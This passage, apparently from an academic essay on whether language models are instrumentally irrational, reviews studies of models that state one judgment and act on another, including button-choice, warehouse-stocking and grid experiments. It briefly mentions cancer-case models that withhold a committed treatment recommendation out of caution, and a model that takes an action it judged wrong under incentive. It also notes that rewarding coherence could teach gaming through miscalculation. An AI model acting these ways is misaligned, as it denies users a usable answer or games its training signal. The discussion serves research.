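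The drop is unlikely to reflect a missing skill, since the models had already shown that they could measure, and Everitt and colleagues found that longer prompts didn't explain it. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them, rather like the woman in the chair. But further measurements would have been helpful without being strictly necessary, and Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model with that background goal could reasonably stop measuring early.

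### Calculating one button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether a model acts on an answer it has just worked out. They gave Gemma2 27B a set of buttons whose average payouts differed and were unknown to it. They told it to write out a standard procedure for such games, calculate a score for each button, and act on the scores. The procedure adds a bonus to the average payout so far of buttons the player has seldom pressed, so that the player keeps exploring.

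Over 64 games of 50 presses each, the model identified the highest-scoring button 87 per cent of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of these cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried when it should have pressed one it had never tried, though the figure is 64 per cent in the paper's introduction.

This is the clearest case in these experiments of a failure to take a known means. The model calculated the scores correctly, so a false belief about them can't explain the result, and pressing a button takes no special skill. A different goal might explain it, since Gemma2 models also kept pressing familiar buttons when nobody had asked them to calculate scores. How serious the failure is also depends on which end we consider. Following the instructions requires pressing the top-scoring button, but a high total payout doesn't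 depend on any single press.

When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard procedure. They also trained the smaller Gemma2 models on the rewards from the models' own games. This training made the models explore more and narrowed the gap between what they worked out and what they did.

Other results called a "knowing-doing gap" are less like the woman in the chair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term for models that write a correct program but make mistakes when they carry out its steps themselves. They do better when a computer runs the program, so they lack a skill. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the button test in a simpler form with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The model mostly failed at working out the answer, reasoning correctly on only 13.7 per cent of turns. It acted on its reasoning in 41.6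 per cent of those turns, while pressing one of the three buttons at random would have matched its answer a third of the time.

Models that reason at length before acting can show much smaller gaps. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models use an outside tool when a task requires one. It subtracted the share of cases in which a model judged wrongly but acted correctly from the share in which it judged correctly but acted wrongly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one version of Qwen3 and 1.96 for the version that reasons first.

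### Four models run a warehouse

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested newer models on a longer task. Each model managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, during which ports became congested, suppliers failed and demand changed. The models had to infer these problems from noisy weekly figures and explain each order in writing, which gave a record of their stated beliefs.

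Each model was scored by comparing its costs with those of two automatic policies. A simple rule that ignores all the warning signs scores 0. A policy that receives the same weekly figures as the model and draws the correct statistical conclusions scores 1. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the statistical policy $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude scored (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932), or 0.26. Each model played the same 50 scenarios once.

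| Model | Hidden problems detected | Mean score | Scenarios in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models detected problems about equally well but responded to them very differently. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting on what they know. That fits the table, but a model can also be right about the problem and wrong about the remedy. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port and ran out of stock. It then ordered nothing, because it had 104 units in transit and thought that more would only add to an oversized pipeline. Those units were stuck behind the congestion. Under the better policy, modest orders continued and arrived once the port cleared. Like the driver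 on 95 North, Claude took what it wrongly believed was the way to its goal.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. GPT-5.4 comes closer to neglecting a known means, since it often mentioned a spike in freight prices but almost never used its option to fix the price in advance. But the prompt gave no advice on strategy, so the model may not have believed that fixing the price would save money. The better policy also used the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a verbal description.

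In the scenarios with long disruptions, 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks in which a model had correctly named a problem still ended with too little stock. Deb and Krishnan also warn against treating this figure as a measure of means-end failure. Weeks in which the models missed the problem went better, because the easiest problems to notice were also the worst.

In medicine, a similar gap may come from caution. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer cases and found that in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of them, the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't commit to a decision. Some identified the test result that should determine the treatment, then listed several treatments side by side. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment. If a model's goal is to avoid harmful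 recommendations rather than to give an answer, holding back may serve that goal well.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

What a model writes may not be what guides its actions, so some researchers also examine its internal activity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate to a target square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs, so it could take a necessary means. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. It may have misjudged the key's use or simply tended to pick up keys. The runs with a door gave no reason to suspect either.

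They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts such as the model's position from its internal activity. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used probes on the same model to estimate its beliefs, and calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. Over 3,194 moves, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

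To get these figures, Okcu and colleagues also needed to know what the model valued, which they inferred from its moves. They used a version of the formula for the drone with b set to 1, so they assumed from the start that the model tends to act on its values. The inferred values predicted only 45.2 per cent of new moves after reasoning and 29.2 per cent before it, while random guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values. Three cases are more striking because the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction, yet chose to move that way. But Okcu and colleagues obtained these reports by questioning the model separately, so it may not have been using that information when it moved.

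*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) responds to a related worry, that a probe may miss whatever governs the model's choices. If the model contains an accurate estimate in an easily readable form and doesn't use it, the paper counts that as a gap between belief and action, whatever the mechanism. It also reports the same gap for beliefs the model has stated. This definition is sensible for engineering, but a means-end norm applies to what an agent believes. Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) distinguishes the information a system contains from the information that shapes its conclusions. If a system contains a fact that plays no part in its choices, it is doubtful that the system believes it, much as I don't believe everything in the books on my shelves.

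### Two meanings of "incoherent"

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measures a model's incoherence by giving it the same task many times and dividing its error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the target, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the paper's term for the share of error due to variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same total error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

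Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

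Error-incoherence is different from instrumental incoherence. If the woman in the chair wanted the persimmon and knew where it was, but stayed put every day, she would break the means-end norm each time and her error-incoherence would still be 0. A man who wanted a different fruit each morning and promptly fetched it would never break the norm, but he would look erratic if he were scored on fetching persimmons. Bias also depends on a target the experimenters choose, so a large bias doesn't show whether a model had another goal or the wrong beliefs.

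Variance does matter for interpreting the other experiments, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes state one judgment and act on another by chance. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of moral judgment, shows how large this effect can be. The model OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong in about 19 per cent of a selected set of scenarios. That rate was only 10 percentage points higher than in versions that gave it no incentive to misbehave, with an uncertainty range from 2 to 18, so roughly half of the gap was unrelated to the incentive.

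### What calling a model irrational would add

Gemma2 27B and Qwen 2.5-7B both performed worse than specified, but Qwen mostly got the reasoning wrong, while Gemma worked out the right button and pressed another. Better arithmetic would help Qwen and do little for Gemma, so the word "irrational" might usefully separate the two. But an engineer can explain the difference without that word, and a sceptic about practical reason can accept every part of the explanation. An instrumentalist would add that Gemma violated a requirement of reason, and nobody could test that by running more games.

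Calling the system irrational wouldn't show the engineer what to repair either. Agolli discusses an AI agent that believes a piece of software has a security flaw while judging, on good but misleading evidence, that this belief is unjustified. A wide-scope requirement forbids the combination but doesn't specify which part should go. If developers reward the agent whenever its belief and its judgment agree, it may learn to judge that whatever it already believes is justified. Similarly, developers who rewarded Gemma whenever its calculated button matched the one it pressed might teach it to miscalculate in favour of familiar buttons, which would make it more coherent but no better at the game.

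Agolli suggests treating such a conflict as a reason to check the conclusion, but not to abandon it automatically. When a model names one button and presses another, developers could likewise check both the calculation and the press, since either could be wrong.
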